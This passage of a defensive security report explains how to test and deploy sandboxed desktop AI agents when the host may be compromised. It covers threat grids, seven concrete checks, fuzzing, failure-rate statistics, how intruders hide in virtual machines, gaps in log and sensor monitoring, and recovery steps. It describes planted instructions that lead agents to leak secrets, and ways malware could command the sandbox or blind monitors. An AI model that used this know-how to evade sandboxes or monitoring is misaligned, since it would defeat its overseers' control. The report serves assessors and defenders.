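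The malware could also change the request, add instructions to a document or put misleading text on the screen. If it can operate the app, it may be able to approve an action in the user's name. A sandbox cannot distinguish these inputs from real ones because they arrive through the same channels. Attestation does not help either. Airlock can show which software handled a payment and which rules applied, but Abdollahi and colleagues say this does not establish the intent behind an action the rules permit.

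What an attacker gains from the agent depends on what the agent is authorized to do. Malware in the user's account could have changed the receipt even without an agent, and the employee might also have missed the change. The attacker gains more when the agent can do things the malware cannot, such as send email through a connector that keeps its tokens on a server. A stronger sandbox for the agent's code would not reduce that authority.

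The remedy is to take the agent's inputs from somewhere the attacker does not control. For example, a user can start a cloud task from a phone, use files already stored on a server and leave the laptop disconnected. Malware on the laptop then cannot directly influence the task unless it has already altered those files or gained access to the account. This remedy is unavailable when the agent works on the real desktop, because the desktop is itself the input. A separate Windows session helps somewhat because malware in the user's session cannot as easily alter what the agent sees, but it can still mislead the agent through files shared between the sessions.

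### Which design suits which attacker

On a single-user computer where the main worry is code written by the model, process limits can be enough, or a virtual machine if the code is likely to be hostile. On a shared computer, separate accounts provide much of the protection. Users who expect malware in their own account get more protection from remote execution than from a stronger local virtual machine, as long as the login is secure. Companies should also consider how well they can monitor the agent, because the designs that isolate it best tend to be the hardest to monitor from the host.

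In the table, † marks an entry inferred from the design. The other entries come from a published test or the developers' own description. "Exposed" means an attacker at that starting position can probably command, alter or bypass the sandbox. The entries cover false input only where they mention instructions.

| Design | Web page | Hostile file or project | Malware in the user's account | Another ordinary account | Administrator or kernel |
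|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process limits in the user's account | No route unless the product runs a local server† | Limited to permitted files and addresses | Exposed, with little added gain† | Blocked by account permissions† | Exposed; outside Sandlock's threat model |
| Codex on Windows, with two accounts | No route unless the product runs a local server† | Can read widely; writes limited and network blocked by default | Exposed through the controller, with little added gain† | Blocked unless it gets the sandbox accounts' passwords† | Exposed† |
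| Windows session container | No route unless the product runs a local server† | Limited by the policy | Separate desktop helps; policy and instructions may be exposed† | Blocked by account permissions† | Exposed† |
| Local virtual machine | Depends on local servers and forwarded ports† | Limited to the guest and whatever the host shares | Exposed in Cowork on macOS, with concealment as the main gain | Depends on who can call the control channel† | Exposed† |
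| Remote execution | No route to the sandbox unless the desktop app accepts the page's requests† | Limited to the remote sandbox, connectors and connected folders | Sandbox out of reach; login and folder link exposed† | Blocked unless it gets the login† | Sandbox out of reach; login and folder link exposed† |
| Airlock (research prototype) | Depends on how the user's commands reach it† | Limited by rules in the second virtual machine | Sandbox protected; instructions exposed† | Sandbox protected† | Sandbox's memory protected by design; instructions exposed and service can be stopped† |

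## Testing a sandbox from a compromised host

A sandbox whose design looks sound can fail in the version someone has installed, or may not be there at all. *SaltBench* (2026), a study of AI agents that write machine-checked software, reports a missing sandbox in its own tools. The program that judged the agents' work was described as sandboxed in a comment in its code. When the researchers searched the file, they found only that comment, and the program had been running unconfined.

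Customers usually cannot read a commercial product's code, but they can test what it does. An assessor can do this in five steps: turn the vendor's promises into statements that a test could disprove, arrange them in a grid, run simple checks, send the product malformed requests, and repeat everything at each release. The assessor works from an attacker's position but takes only harmless actions, such as planting a text file.

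Some tests alter system files or may crash a high-privilege service, so they should run on spare machines that the assessor's organisation owns. Each machine needs two ordinary user accounts, an administrator account for setup, and dummy documents and login keys. The assessor also needs a test server that is not on the sandbox's list of permitted addresses.

A physical computer is a better test host than a virtual one, because a sandbox that is itself a virtual machine may behave differently inside another. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had this kind of problem when it built Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI turned off virtualization-based security because it worked badly with nested virtual machines.

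### Turning promises into statements that can fail

A claim about a sandbox is testable only if it specifies where the attacker starts, what the tester does and what must happen next. Vendors often call a sandbox "isolated" or "secure", but these words are too vague for any test result to disprove.

| What a vendor might promise | Statement that can fail |
|---|---|
| The sandbox runs a trusted system | If a program in the user's account alters the image, the altered image does not start |
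| The agent sees only the folders you choose | Guest root cannot see a test file in a folder the user never attached |
| Only our app controls the sandbox | The service refuses a test program that the vendor did not sign, whichever account runs it |
| Network access is limited | Guest root cannot reach a test server that is missing from the list |

When a vendor's promises are too vague to turn into testable statements, an assessor can use the controls that NVIDIA calls mandatory instead. For example, NVIDIA wants the agent to be unable to change its own configuration files, with no option for the user to approve the change. The testable statement is "a command from the agent cannot alter the agent's settings file, whatever the user clicks." NVIDIA's list addresses hostile content that the agent reads, so the assessor has to add statements about the control channel and the image.

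One promise may need several statements, because a product can have several routes to the same data. In *SaltBench*, the operating system's sandbox stopped the agent's shell commands from reading protected folders, but it did not restrict the agent's own file-reading tool, which ran outside the sandbox. Cowork's local mode similarly runs shell commands in the virtual machine and file tools on the host, so each needs its own test.

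### Drawing the grid

The grid has a row for each of the attacker's starting positions and a column for each thing the sandbox should protect. For a local sandbox, the columns usually include the image, files the user did not attach, the network limit, the host's administrator rights and control over the sandbox. The assessor then marks each cell the vendor claims to defend.

If the vendor has said nothing about a cell, it helps to ask before testing, because the answer determines whether a failure counts as a broken promise. Some cells, such as malware in the user's account reading the user's files, can stay empty because the attacker gains nothing. Others are worth testing even though the vendor disclaims them. For instance, a company that relies on endpoint detection needs to know whether malware can run code inside the virtual machine.

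The tester also has to confirm that the attacker starts from the intended position. In AISI's Zero Energy, a router misconfiguration let the AI models under test reach protected internal servers without first breaking into the outward-facing ones. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version will test an outside start and an inside start separately. A similar mistake is easy to make on a desktop. The product will look weaker than it is if the "ordinary" test account belongs to the administrators' group, and stronger if a company policy stops the test program from running.

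### Seven checks

These checks cover the main ways in which published attacks have succeeded. Each has a yes-or-no answer.

| Statement | What the tester does | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| The service refuses an unapproved client | Runs an unsigned program that asks only for the service's status, first as the user and then from a second account | The service refuses both times |
| One client cannot reach another's session | Opens two sessions and has the first client ask to run a harmless program in the second | The service refuses, and no new process appears in the second session |
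| The service ignores the caller's choice of user and network policy | Asks for a process that runs as root and can contact any address | The service refuses, or starts the process with the session's normal user and limits |
| An altered image does not start | Closes the app and adds a harmless text file to the image | Start-up stops, or the app installs a clean image and the file is gone |
| The helper refuses a redirected folder | Makes a folder that the helper uses lead to an empty test folder that only administrators can change | The test folder stays empty |
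| Guest root sees only the chosen folders | Grants root in the guest on purpose and looks for marker files in folders that the user did not attach | No marker file is visible |
| The network rule holds against guest root | Tries to contact the test server from the same root account | The server receives nothing, including name lookups |

The version of Cowork that Armadin attacked would probably have passed the first check, because Armadin's code ran inside a signed program. So a tester should also find out whether an ordinary user can write to the folder of any program the service accepts.

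The second and third checks need a client that the service accepts. The vendor can easily build one for testing, but an outsider has to ask for it. Without one, the service refuses the tester at the first check, and the tester cannot know whether it would have enforced the other two rules. The right verdict is then "inconclusive". *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) uses five verdicts (pass, fail, partial, inconclusive and skipped) and does not count an inconclusive result as a pass.

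For the sixth and seventh checks, the tester grants root instead of searching for a flaw that provides it. Before anyone found the kernel flaw behind SharedRoot, a tester with root could have seen the disk that Cowork shared on the Mac.

### Making sure a pass is real

A refusal is convincing only if the same attempt succeeds without the protection. *SaltBench* describes such a test of a repair to its own setup, which added 132 rules for the agent's tools to cover the 11 paths that the sandbox already protected. The test used a canary, a recognisable string planted in a forbidden file. Without the new rules, the canary appeared in the agent's final message. With them, the agent reported that it could not read the file, and the canary appeared nowhere in the transcript.

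The image check needs a similar control. Opening and repacking an image may damage it, and a damaged image will not start whether or not the product checks it. So the tester should also repack an image without adding the marker and confirm that it starts.

Evidence of what happened in a test should come from outside the product being tested. In the image test on Cowork, the log showed a normal start even though the image had changed. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) studied coding agents that had to upload a report and were given hidden instructions to include a secret. They worked out what had happened from saved files and the receiving server's records, not from the logs of the defences they were testing.

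Singh and Srinivasa also chose their rule for recognising a leak before one set of 72 runs, and the rule missed three leaks. Deciding the criteria in advance is still good practice because it stops testers from excusing a failure afterwards, but testers should also keep the raw files and read through some of the apparent passes.

It also matters which part of the system stopped the action. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) tested a real sandbox with 94 commands that its policy should have denied. The researchers had to fix four defects in the way the commands reached the sandbox before they could trust the results. They then counted only 66 of the 94 as tests of the sandbox. The excluded commands included five that the agent itself had declined. The agent may agree to run those commands another time, so its refusals don't show whether the sandbox would block them.

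Of the 66 commands, 61 were refused and 5 ran. Three of those deleted files inside the workspace. The fourth result was unusable because the agent's leftover files had contaminated it. The fifth command deleted a decoy file outside the workspace, on another drive, and reported success with no sign of a denial. A test that looked only for error messages, or that placed decoys on only one drive, would have missed this deletion.

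A sandbox that blocks everything passes every security check, so the tester also has to run ordinary tasks. In Singh and Srinivasa's experiments, a restrictive sandbox prevented all the observed harm but let the agents finish only 6 of 8 legitimate tasks in one set and 12 of 24 in another. Letting a program on the host send approved requests made the uploads work again, but the program also sent the secrets. A filter that looked for complete lines from the secret file kept all the legitimate tasks working, but two attacks got past it by sending the secret value without the rest of its line.

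### Sending malformed requests

The seven checks cover mistakes someone has already thought of. To look for others, the tester can use fuzzing, in which a program sends huge numbers of altered requests and records how the target reacts. The control channel is a good target because its developers may have tested it mainly with requests from their own app.

The fuzzer starts from valid requests and changes them. It might leave out a field, repeat one, replace a number with text, make a value extremely long, name a session that has ended or send the steps of a task in the wrong order. Outsiders may not have a list of the commands, but the service's error messages can supply one, as they did for Armadin. The tester should run the fuzzer both as an approved client and as an unapproved one. If an unapproved client can crash the service, the service is processing requests before checking who sent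 them.

Most fuzzers look for crashes, which is not enough here. Armadin's request was well formed, and the service carried it out without complaint. After each request, the test should therefore also confirm that:

- every new process in the guest runs as its session's own user
- the test server has received nothing
- the protected test folder is still empty
- the other session has not changed.

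The fuzzer should save each request and restore the machine to a clean state at regular intervals, so the tester can reproduce a failure and find the request that caused it.

Writing a fuzzer achieves little unless someone runs it. One of the five sandbox products that Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared uses Cloud Hypervisor, whose developers have written fuzzers for 18 of its parts. Their automated build checked that the fuzzers compiled but did not run them. In May 2026 the developers fixed a serious flaw that an outside auditor had found by hand in the virtual disk code, one of the 18 parts. Running the fuzzer for that code might have found the flaw earlier.

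### Repeating the tests

A result applies to one version on one system, so the record should include the versions of the app, guest image, hypervisor and host operating system, along with the product's settings. Andronchik and Lokhmakov kept all software versions constant and tested each product with its default settings, which most customers use.

Release notes are a poor guide to which tests a tester can skip. Google's sandbox gVisor often receives a security fix long before anyone publishes the flaw, 165 to 458 days before in recent cases. A new release can also contain old components. Arrakis, another of the five products, missed two security fixes because it kept the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for at least 471 days, while the hypervisor's developers published 12 newer releases. Running the whole set of tests every time is simpler and safer.

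Desktop agents can also change without a new release, because vendors can turn functions on and off remotely. Running the tests monthly between releases would catch some of these changes. Any flaw that a test or an outside researcher finds should get a permanent check, since later code changes can bring it back.

A sandbox that passes a test can later fail it without changing, because attackers improve. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security puts the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network, so the result does not show that the models could do this to a well-monitored company. But the models devised new techniques during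 the runs, and a fixed list of checks cannot cover techniques that attackers have yet to invent.

### An example grid

Suppose a company is considering Tallow 5.1, a fictional desktop agent for Windows. Tallow runs the agent's code in a separate local virtual machine for each session, and a service with SYSTEM rights manages these machines. The service accepts requests only from programs running as the signed-in user, but does not check which program is calling.

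The vendor claims that web pages and other user accounts cannot command the sandbox, and that an altered image does not start. It also claims that code in the sandbox can reach only the attached folders, the permitted addresses and its own session, and that Tallow gives no ordinary program higher rights on the host. The vendor does not claim to stop malware in the user's account from commanding the sandbox, and its claims do not cover attackers with administrator rights.

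The company tests the cells that matter. A dash means that the attacker has no route or nothing to gain.

| Starting position | Command the sandbox or another session | Start an altered image | Read unattached files | Get past the network limit | Gain higher rights on the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | Claimed: pass | – | – | – | – |
| Hostile file or project, tested as guest root | Claimed: pass | Claimed: pass | Claimed: fail | Claimed: pass | Claimed: skipped |
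| Malware in the user's account | No claim: fail | Claimed: inconclusive | – | No claim: fail | Claimed: pass |
| Another ordinary account | Claimed: pass | Claimed: pass | Claimed: pass | – | Claimed: pass |
| Administrator or kernel | No claim | No claim | No claim | No claim | No claim |

The claimed failure came from the sixth check. Guest root could see a marker file in the user's Pictures folder, which nobody had attached.

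The image test was inconclusive. Tallow correctly refused to start after the tester added a marker to the root image. It also did not start with an altered kernel, but it did not start with an unaltered kernel repacked in the same way either, so the kernel failure may not have come from a security check.

The company skipped one test, a search for ways out through the hypervisor, because it lacks the specialists to do it. Both unclaimed failures came from the third check. The service let a program in the user's account start a process as root and choose its own list of permitted addresses. The fuzzer had missed this flaw because none of its 30,000 requests broke any of the rules.

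Tallow passed 9 of the 12 cells that its vendor claims, but a score of 75% would give the company no useful information. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, propose that a claim about a deployed system can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. By that rule, the claim that code in the sandbox reaches only the attached folders has failed, regardless of the network test results. The claim about altered images remains undecided until the company repeats the kernel test. The evidence supports the claim about higher rights only against attackers who start on the host. The claim about web pages and other accounts holds for version 5.1.

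The company should not let Tallow 5.1 open documents from outsiders on a computer with sensitive files until the vendor stops sharing the user's other folders. If the company needs the product sooner, it could run Tallow in a separate Windows account that holds only the files for the task.

The vendor made no claim about two of the cells, so it has not broken a promise there, but it should still have the service choose the user and the addresses. A company that cannot monitor the inside of the virtual machine may reject the product anyway, because malware could hide there.

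### What zero failures mean

When a test can be repeated at random, the number of passes says something about the failure rate. Suppose each trial fails with an unknown probability p, and the trials are independent. The probability that all n trials pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value for which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

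p ≈ 3 / n.

By the rule of three, if none of 300 random trials fails, the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. A product that failed 1% of the time would still pass all 300 trials about once in 20 attempts, because 0.99^300 is 0.049.

Malware on the host can keep attacking the sandbox. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^100, or about 63% when p is 1%.

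| Random trials with no failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of a success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | More than 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 1% |

The sandbox in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* let one of 66 commands through, or 1.5%. If those commands had been a random sample, the true failure rate could have been as high as about 7%.

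The rule applies only when the trials vary at random. An unsigned program that requests the service's status will probably get the same response 300 times, so those 300 attempts amount to one trial. The rule suits fuzzing, tests that depend on timing (such as swapping a folder just after the service has checked it), and tests of the model, whose behaviour varies from run to run.

Even then, the limit applies only to the kind of trial the tester ran, and an attacker who adapts does not choose inputs at random. Suppose Tallow's fuzzer filled in the user's name with four random lowercase letters. There are 26^4 = 456,976 such names, so the chance of trying "root" in 30,000 requests is about 6%. The 0.01% limit would be correct for random names, but an attacker would try "root" first. The fuzzer should therefore mix random values with ones a person would expect to be dangerous, such as the names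 of built-in accounts. This makes it more likely to find flaws, but no number of clean runs gives a limit on what a determined attacker can do.

### How good the published evidence is

Most public knowledge of inward attacks on desktop agents comes from experts who each found one flaw and tested it on one or a few versions. For example, Armadin tested one release of Claude Desktop and AHA! tested three.

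These findings are strong evidence of failure, because a single counterexample refutes a claim such as "guest root sees only the chosen folders". They do not show whether the next version fails, how many other flaws remain or whether a competing product is safer. Researchers also choose which products to examine and have little reason to publish failed attacks.

A product may therefore have no published flaws only because nobody has examined it. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no published vulnerabilities in libkrun, the software behind one of their five sandboxes, but they also found no public fuzzing or academic study of it. They classified the risk as unmeasured and warned against taking the clean record as a sign of safety.

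Most studies that compare several products do not start from a compromised host. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* examined OpenClaw and three similar agents and found that several protections failed even against attackers who could only give the agent text to read. In all four agents, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text. Andronchik and Lokhmakov assume that the host is trustworthy and exclude attacks on the software that manages the sandboxes, which is what Armadin attacked.

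Hacking contests also leave out attacks from a compromised host. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports that the Pwn2Own contest in Berlin in 2026 had a category for Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Contestants demonstrated flaws in all three, although the vendors already knew about some of those in Claude Code and Codex. Entries had to attack through something like a web page, a repository or a media file, so an attack by a program already on the computer would not have qualified. Benchmarks that test whether AI agents can break out of containers, such as the SandboxEscapeBench that AISI introduced in March 2026, start inside the sandbox and so do not measure attacks from the host.

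Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of the systems in which coding agents run. Five propose or evaluate ways to isolate agents and six propose ways to control their permissions, but none of these compares the two approaches on a shared benchmark. Researchers who proposed a defence usually built the attacks they tested it against. One system in the review stopped every high-risk command in its developers' own evaluation.

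Tests on material from real use can give very different results. One team collected 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that developers had published on GitHub and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% of them could be bypassed, depending on the type of bypass. Such lists are among the weakest defences, so the figures do not apply to virtual machines. But they suggest that a perfect score against attacks the testers designed themselves deserves some suspicion.

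#### Conformance tests and formal models

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) comes closer to the procedure above. It describes conformance tests, which check whether a program follows its own rules. The tests covered 237 agent definitions, the files that specify what each agent may do. The researchers deliberately broke the rules in several ways, including changing files on disk after the system had recorded their checksums and giving forbidden tools to read-only agents. The file changes resemble the altered-image check because they imitate someone who can write to the computer's disk. The researchers say these tests show whether the mechanism rejects bad input, not how well it works in practice.

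The tests in *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) also check only whether a control, such as an operating-system sandbox, works at the most basic level, not how well it works. When the researchers test a control more than once, they try a different route each time. Assessors should do the same, because a second route may reveal a gap that repeating the first would miss.

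Formal models aim for more, because a mathematical proof covers every possible input. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a small programming language for agents and rules for where sensitive data may flow. It uses the proof checker Lean to prove the security properties of the program that runs this language, so every agent written in the language inherits them. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) works towards proofs that an agent's add-on stays within its declared abilities. The software that loads the add-on can check the signed evidence at each load, as AHA! recommends for Cowork's image.

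Both models describe layers above the sandbox. Their guarantees also hold only if the verified program is the one that runs, and malware in the user's account may be able to replace that program or change it in memory. A vendor who adopts them still has to test the service, the image and the helper on a real computer.

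## Running a sandboxed agent on machines that may be compromised

A sandbox that passes every test can still be a poor choice for a company that cannot monitor it or clean it up after a break-in. Administrators deciding whether to install a desktop agent should consider monitoring and cleanup, both of which are harder with a local virtual machine.

### What the security team can see

Anthropic acknowledges that endpoint detection software on the host cannot monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Companies can get some of the missing information from four sources.

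| Source | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor inside the virtual machine (beta) | Programs running in the guest | Cloud sessions, and possibly an attacker with guest root |
| Exported event logs | The agent's prompts, tool calls and approvals | Commands that reach the virtual machine without going through the agent |
| Compliance API, a feed of account records from Anthropic | Session transcripts, sign-ins and changes to settings | The same commands |
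| Network inspection on the host | Traffic leaving the virtual machine | Anything in the guest that sends no traffic |

In May 2026 Anthropic said that administrators retrieve the exported logs afterwards and that this was "not the same as live monitoring". Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* now describes a real-time stream that a company can feed into its usual security tools. Even if the events arrive promptly, they cover the agent's actions, not those of every program in the guest. Malware that sends commands directly to the virtual machine, as Armadin did, submits no prompt and makes no tool call, so it probably leaves no event.

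The logs also depend on the host. Anthropic says that for local sessions, the log exporter runs on the user's device by default and sends events over that device's network. Malware on the device may be able to block the exporter, so a security team should investigate a computer that is in use but has stopped sending events.

By default, current versions export only metadata, such as the name of each tool, whether it succeeded and which folders the user connected. They omit the commands the agent ran and the paths of the files it opened. A company that wants these details for an investigation must enable them in the logs through device policy before the incident. The logging system will then hold employees' prompts and file names, so it needs strict access rules.

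On the Enterprise plan, the Compliance API provides records that should be harder for malware on the laptop to suppress, because they come from Anthropic. Help Net Security's *Security tools can now scan Claude Enterprise chats and uploads* (2026) reports that the API covers Cowork sessions down to individual tool calls, and that only an organisation's Primary Owner can turn it on. Anthropic's guide refers to retrieving "remote sessions", which may not cover local ones, so an administrator who relies on the local mode should run a test task and check that it appears in the records.

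The security sensor inside the virtual machine comes closest to restoring what the company lost. Anthropic's *Enterprise configuration for Claude Desktop* lists two device-policy settings for it, one for the location of the security vendor's signed package and one for the vendor's name. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells endpoint detection software, announced with Anthropic that its Falcon sensor can run inside Cowork on Windows and Mac.

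The announcement includes no test against an attacker who controls the guest. Someone with guest root may be able to stop the sensor, and an altered image may start without it. If a virtual machine starts and its sensor does not report in, a company should therefore treat that as a warning sign.

### Intruders already hide in virtual machines

Criminals were using virtual machines to hide their activity years before desktop agents existed. MITRE ATT&CK's *Hide Artifacts* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, gives several examples. The Ragnar Locker ransomware ran in a stripped-down Windows XP virtual machine and encrypted the host's files through a shared folder. The operators of the Maze ransomware used a Windows 7 virtual machine with access to the victim company's network drives. LoudMiner mined cryptocurrency in a small Linux virtual machine.

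A more recent case involves Hyper-V, the hypervisor that Cowork uses on Windows. *Curly COMrades* (Vrabie, Schipor and Zugec, 2025) describes an espionage campaign that the security company Bitdefender investigated with Georgia's national cybersecurity team. The attackers, who Bitdefender says support Russian interests, turned on Hyper-V on selected Windows 10 computers and installed a Linux virtual machine, which they named WSL after the Windows feature that developers use to run Linux. The virtual machine held only two custom programs, one for running commands remotely and one for relaying traffic, and needed 120 MB of disk space and 256 MB of memory.

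Intruders value this concealment enough to build hidden virtual machines themselves. But such a machine can be about 1/80 the size of Cowork's 10 GB root image, so an attacker does not need Cowork to avoid a large download.

Cowork makes hiding easier in two other ways. First, turning on Hyper-V requires administrator rights, but malware may be able to use Cowork's existing virtual machine without them. Second, MITRE ATT&CK advises defenders to look for unusual virtualization activity and to turn off Hyper-V where nobody needs it, but on a computer that runs Cowork locally, Hyper-V has to stay on and a running virtual machine is normal.

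An intruder hiding in a guest can still be detected. The Curly COMrades' traffic left through the host's network connection, where Vrabie and colleagues say security software can detect it. To reach other computers, the group also misused login tickets on the Windows host, outside the virtual machine. Bitdefender sells products for detecting both, but the reasoning applies to any vendor's products. Malware in Cowork's guest would also have to send out what it stole, although traffic to Anthropic's address would look ordinary.

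The published attacks on Cowork's virtual machine described above are researchers' demonstrations, not real intrusions. The history of the technique is a reason to take the risk seriously, but it does not show how often attackers will use an agent's virtual machine instead of bringing their own.

### Choosing how to deploy the agent

Armadin advises organisations that do not need Cowork to uninstall Claude Desktop, which also removes the Windows service that Armadin used in its attack. Uninstalling is the only option that completely removes the extra advantage the agent gives an attacker, and users who never run the agent lose nothing. The organisation can then turn off Hyper-V if no other software needs it, which makes any new virtual machine easier to notice.

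A device policy can turn off Cowork and keep the rest of the app. It is unclear from Anthropic's list of policies whether this also removes the service, so administrators should check. People who lose Cowork may also switch to a personal account or another agent. A separate policy requires users to sign in to Claude Desktop with an approved organisation. Enterprise owners can set a similar limit in their account settings, but anyone using the computer can remove it.

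Employees who need the agent are usually better off with cloud sessions, which keep the sandbox off the laptop and avoid SharedRoot.

The drawback is that any local file the agent opens leaves the device. Anthropic saves sessions and their files to the employee's account and says it does not use Team and Enterprise data to train Claude. That promise is not enough for a company whose contracts or regulators require files to stay on its own machines. The company's security team also has to rely on Anthropic's records of the session.

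A company that wants to manage the remote machine itself could consider Windows 365 for Agents, which it can manage through Intune, but the files still leave the laptop.

**Restricting local connectors and extensions** leaves an attacker fewer programs to exploit or replace, and a misled agent fewer ways to act. These programs link the agent to things on the computer, such as a database, and run on the host, outside the virtual machine. Turning them off makes sense for employees who only work with documents, but some developers will lose tools they depend on.

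Administrators need one policy for extensions and another for connectors that users add themselves, because an extension can still start a local connector when only the second kind is blocked. Enterprise owners can also set both policies from their account settings, but a policy on the computer overrides those settings, so an old, permissive policy can undo a new restriction. On Windows, Anthropic recommends machine-wide policies, which ordinary malware in the user's account cannot change.

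None of this stops malware from commanding the virtual machine.

**Companies can limit which programs may run.** Under application control, the operating system runs only programs the company has approved. This can stop malware before it reaches the sandbox, and MITRE ATT&CK recommends it against unapproved virtualization software. Armadin also recommends application control, because it can reduce the number of accounts in which an attack like Armadin's would work.

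The rules on approved programs have to cover libraries too, since Armadin's code was a library inside an approved program. They apply only on the host, because the guest has to run code that the model has just written, which can't be on a list of approved programs. The list takes work to keep up to date and suits office computers better than developers' machines.

SiliconANGLE reports that Armadin suggests an alert when the Windows library it replaced loads from outside the system folder. To catch variations, a broader rule could raise an alert whenever a program signed by Anthropic loads an unsigned library from a folder the user can change. This rule will produce some false alarms at first, and it helps only if someone responds, because the attacker's code is already running by then.

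Companies that have to keep the local mode should combine the last three measures by adding the sensor inside the virtual machine, turning on detailed logs and letting the app update itself. By default, the app can wait up to 72 hours before restarting to apply an update it has prepared, but administrators can shorten that delay.

### Why cleaning the host is not enough

After security software deletes malware from an employee's laptop, the host may be clean, but an altered root image can start the attacker's code again the next time the employee opens a local session. The agent may also reload instructions that the attacker planted.

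Reinstalling the operating system removes an altered image, but restoring the app's data from a backup made after the break-in can bring it back. Reinstalling does not affect anything stored elsewhere. A cloud task that the malware started can keep running on Anthropic's servers, and the agent keeps its permission to use the employee's email or company database. A stolen login works from any computer until someone cancels it.

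### Recovery after a break-in

Recovery therefore has to cover the host, the sandbox and the account. The administrator should work from a clean computer, because malware on the affected one could capture new passwords.

1. **Disconnect the computer.** Isolating the host is also the first thing Elastic advises when its rule detects a changed image. Anthropic says a cloud session cannot reach the device while the desktop app is offline, so disconnecting also stops cloud tasks from opening local files. It does not stop the tasks themselves. Leave Cowork closed, because its next start would wipe the session disk and any evidence there.

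2. **Revoke the agent's access.** End the employee's open sessions, stop scheduled tasks and sign the account out everywhere. Confirm that both the employee's login and the guest's separate session token have stopped working. Cancel any API keys too. Remove connector permissions in Claude and also in the connected service, such as the email provider, which may keep its own list of authorised apps. Cloud session tokens expire within hours, but an attacker can do a lot in that time.

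3. **Replace the sandbox image and settings.** Save a copy of the image and the app's logs for investigators first. Then clean the host, or reinstall its operating system if the attacker may have had administrator rights. Only after that, delete the stored image so that the app downloads a new one, as Elastic recommends. Malware that is still on the host could alter the new copy as easily as the old one. Reset the agent's settings, hooks, extensions and instruction files to known good versions. Check the memory and scheduled tasks in the online account as well, since reinstalling the app may not touch them.

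4. **Review what the agent did.** Start from the earliest sign of the intrusion, not the day someone noticed it. Each prompt in the exported logs has an identifier that links it to every resulting action. Ask the employee to pick out prompts they do not recognise, and look at the actions that followed. An approval in the log does not prove that the employee gave it, because malware may have clicked the button. Check recent sign-ins, changes to settings and files that the agent wrote to shared folders or code repositories, which other people's computers may run.

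5. **Change every credential the agent could reach.** The list includes login keys in connected folders, passwords in project files and accounts that were signed in to a browser the agent used. On a Mac that ran local sessions, assume that the agent could reach any file the app could open. Credentials for important systems should not wait until the review is finished.

A clean log review does not prove that nothing happened. Anthropic warns that when a malicious tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Commands that malware sends directly to the virtual machine may not appear in the agent's logs. If investigators cannot rule out such activity, they should check the company's network records for unexplained traffic from the computer. They should also change every credential the agent could have reached, not just those the logs show it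 opened.

Once the computer is back in use, the administrator should start one test session and check that the sensor is sending data and the logs are arriving. The same altered image or unfamiliar prompts on a second computer would suggest that the attacker spread through a shared project or account.

People on individual plans have much less evidence to examine after a break-in. Anthropic offers the exported logs only on Team and Enterprise plans, and session transcripts through the Compliance API only on Enterprise. Individual users can look through their task history, but they should assume that the attacker saw everything the agent could open, and they should first change any credentials it contained.
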